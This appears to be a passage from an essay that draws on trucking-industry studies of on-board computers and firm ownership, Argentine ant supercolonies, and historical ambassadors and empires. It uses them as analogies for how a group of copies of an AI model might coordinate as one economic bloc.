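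Their explanation for the monitoring effect concerns drivers who also unload and sort cargo. Such a driver can take a long time to unload and then speed to make up for it, and companies with their own trucks can manage this better than hired carriers can. A trip recorder shows how long the driver spent at each stop. As this explanation predicts, the recorders mattered for packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers often handle, and had almost no effect on hauls of raw materials and bulky goods.

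The evidence doesn't fully establish cause and effect, because more regular shipments during these years could have led some companies both to install recorders and to buy trucks. Baker and Hubbard tried to rule this out by using factors that affect adoption but not ownership, such as how often trucks leave their home state, since the computers simplify fuel tax records for those trips. But these factors predicted the two types of computer too similarly for the method to separate the effects of monitoring from those of dispatch. The estimates pointed in the same direction as before but were imprecise.

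A companion study, Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, looked at drivers who own their trucks. On long trips, a driver can drive fast and rest longer, which wears out the truck. An owner pays for that wear himself, but he can also refuse the return load that the dispatcher has found, so the two have to bargain. Computers that record how a truck is driven reveal bad driving whoever owns the truck, which removes a reason for drivers to be owners. A rise in the use of these computers from zero to 20% went with an 8% fall in the share of driver-owned trucks, and a 15% fall on long hauls. Trucks with computers had better fuel economy, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for owners, which suggests that the computers changed how people drove.

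The main estimates of driver ownership come from the 426 groups, out of 3,676, that had both driver-owners and company drivers in both years. A simpler calculation that included all the groups gave an effect near zero. Baker and Hubbard argue that this understates the effect, since nearly half the groups had no driver-owners in either year and so could not lose any.

Copies would not race to the next stop to rest, so a bloc that ran trucks would get the benefit of trip recorders without installing them. The trucking evidence suggests that this saving should favour larger firms, though it led to only a modest shift in ownership in that industry. The bloc would still benefit from better dispatch. In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, Hubbard estimated that advanced on-board computers raised capacity use in 1997 by 13% in the trucks that had them and by 3% across the industry. The gains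 were larger than in 1992, perhaps because firms needed time to learn how to use the computers, and were concentrated in certain hauls.

Better dispatch favoured hired carriers partly because of incentives that copies don't need. A carrier that owns its trucks keeps the profit from a good return load, so it searches harder than an employee or broker would. Carriers also serve many companies and so know more about who has goods to move. This advantage would still matter to a bloc, because a dispatcher who sees the loads of fifty companies is more likely to fill an empty truck than one who sees only one company's, whatever their motives.

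When a company sells its trucks and hires a carrier, its own staff plan fewer trips, but the carrier's dispatcher can plan the company's loads together with those of other companies. The firm shrinks while the number of loads on one schedule grows, so the trucking results don't mean that better information makes joint plans smaller.

Baker and Hubbard contrast their result with the historian Alfred Chandler's account of nineteenth-century capitalism, in which the telegraph made large integrated firms possible by letting managers coordinate over long distances. They think the difference arises because they separated coordination from incentives, which few studies of organisations do. They leave open whether the pattern holds outside trucking. Their result fits Coase's caution about inventions that make managing and buying cheaper at the same time.

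### Ants that don't fight each other

In all these firms, people still had different interests, and the technologies reduced only some of the resulting costs. Argentine ants are a natural example of a very large group with little internal conflict. In their native South America, ants from neighbouring colonies usually fight, but in southern Europe, which the species reached through human trade, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart do not.

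In a 2002 study, Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller collected ants along the coast from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain and put workers from different places together. The ants belonged to two supercolonies, sets of nests whose members accept each other. Workers from the same supercolony never attacked each other, however far apart their nests were, but those from different supercolonies always fought fiercely. The larger supercolony stretched over 6,000 kilometres, and the researchers called it the largest cooperative unit ever recorded.

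The ants stay at peace over this distance without sending messages across it. They recognise each other by chemicals on their bodies, so an ant from Italy can immediately treat one from Spain as a nestmate when they meet. Maintaining membership takes no extra communication as the supercolony grows, because each ant only has to check the ants it meets.

Finding food depends on much more local signals. An Argentine ant that has found food leaves a scent trail, which other ants follow and strengthen. In 1989, Simon Goss, Serge Aron, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and Jacques Pasteels gave a colony two bridges to its food, one twice as long as the other. Ants that happened to take the short bridge came back sooner, so its scent built up faster, and soon most of the ants were using it, though no ant had compared the two. But when the experimenters opened the short bridge only after the ants had marked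 the long one, most ants kept to the long one. The colony had no way to pass on the news that a better route had opened, even if some ants crossed it.

A trail guides only the ants that come across it. A nest in Galicia can't learn about a rich source of food in Liguria or send ants to it. The larger supercolony therefore forages as a great many separate groups, even though its members act as a single group when they meet a rival.

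The comparison with copies of an AI model fails in several ways. Argentine ants are not clones. Giraud and colleagues found considerable genetic differences between places, and ants in the same nest are effectively no more related to each other than to the rest of the supercolony. Biologists usually explain the sacrifices of worker ants by their close kinship with the queen's offspring, so they regard these supercolonies as an evolutionary puzzle. Giraud and colleagues suggested that the ants lost much of the variation in their recognition chemicals after arriving in Europe. If so, the ants may be peaceful because they can't tell each other apart, which is a weaker bond than shared goals. Copies that want the same outcome would have a reason to help distant members, while the ants merely refrain from attacking them.

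Ants also don't plan, whereas a bloc of copies could agree on next year's work, send the plan to every member in seconds, and number the members so that each knew its part. Ants therefore show that a group can be peaceful while doing little together, but not how much a group of copies could achieve. They are better evidence about membership, because they show that a group can keep peace among members spread over thousands of kilometres, with no central office or long-distance messages, provided that each member can recognise the others.

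### One side, many plans

Governments have also had members who were on the same side but had to act separately. Bloom and colleagues give the example of ambassadors, who a century ago could decide matters up to war and peace because asking their government took too long. Modern ambassadors serve their countries as their predecessors did, but they make few major decisions because faster communication lets their governments decide at home.

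Hanson's post describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale in ancient empires, which sometimes covered wide areas but took little part in most local activities as long as the provinces paid tribute. The tribute moved slowly and followed a fixed rule, so the capital didn't need to know much about each province. An empire could therefore act as a single group in collecting revenue while its provinces acted separately in almost everything else. Because its members had conflicting interests, it also needed soldiers to collect the tribute, an expense that a bloc of copies would avoid.
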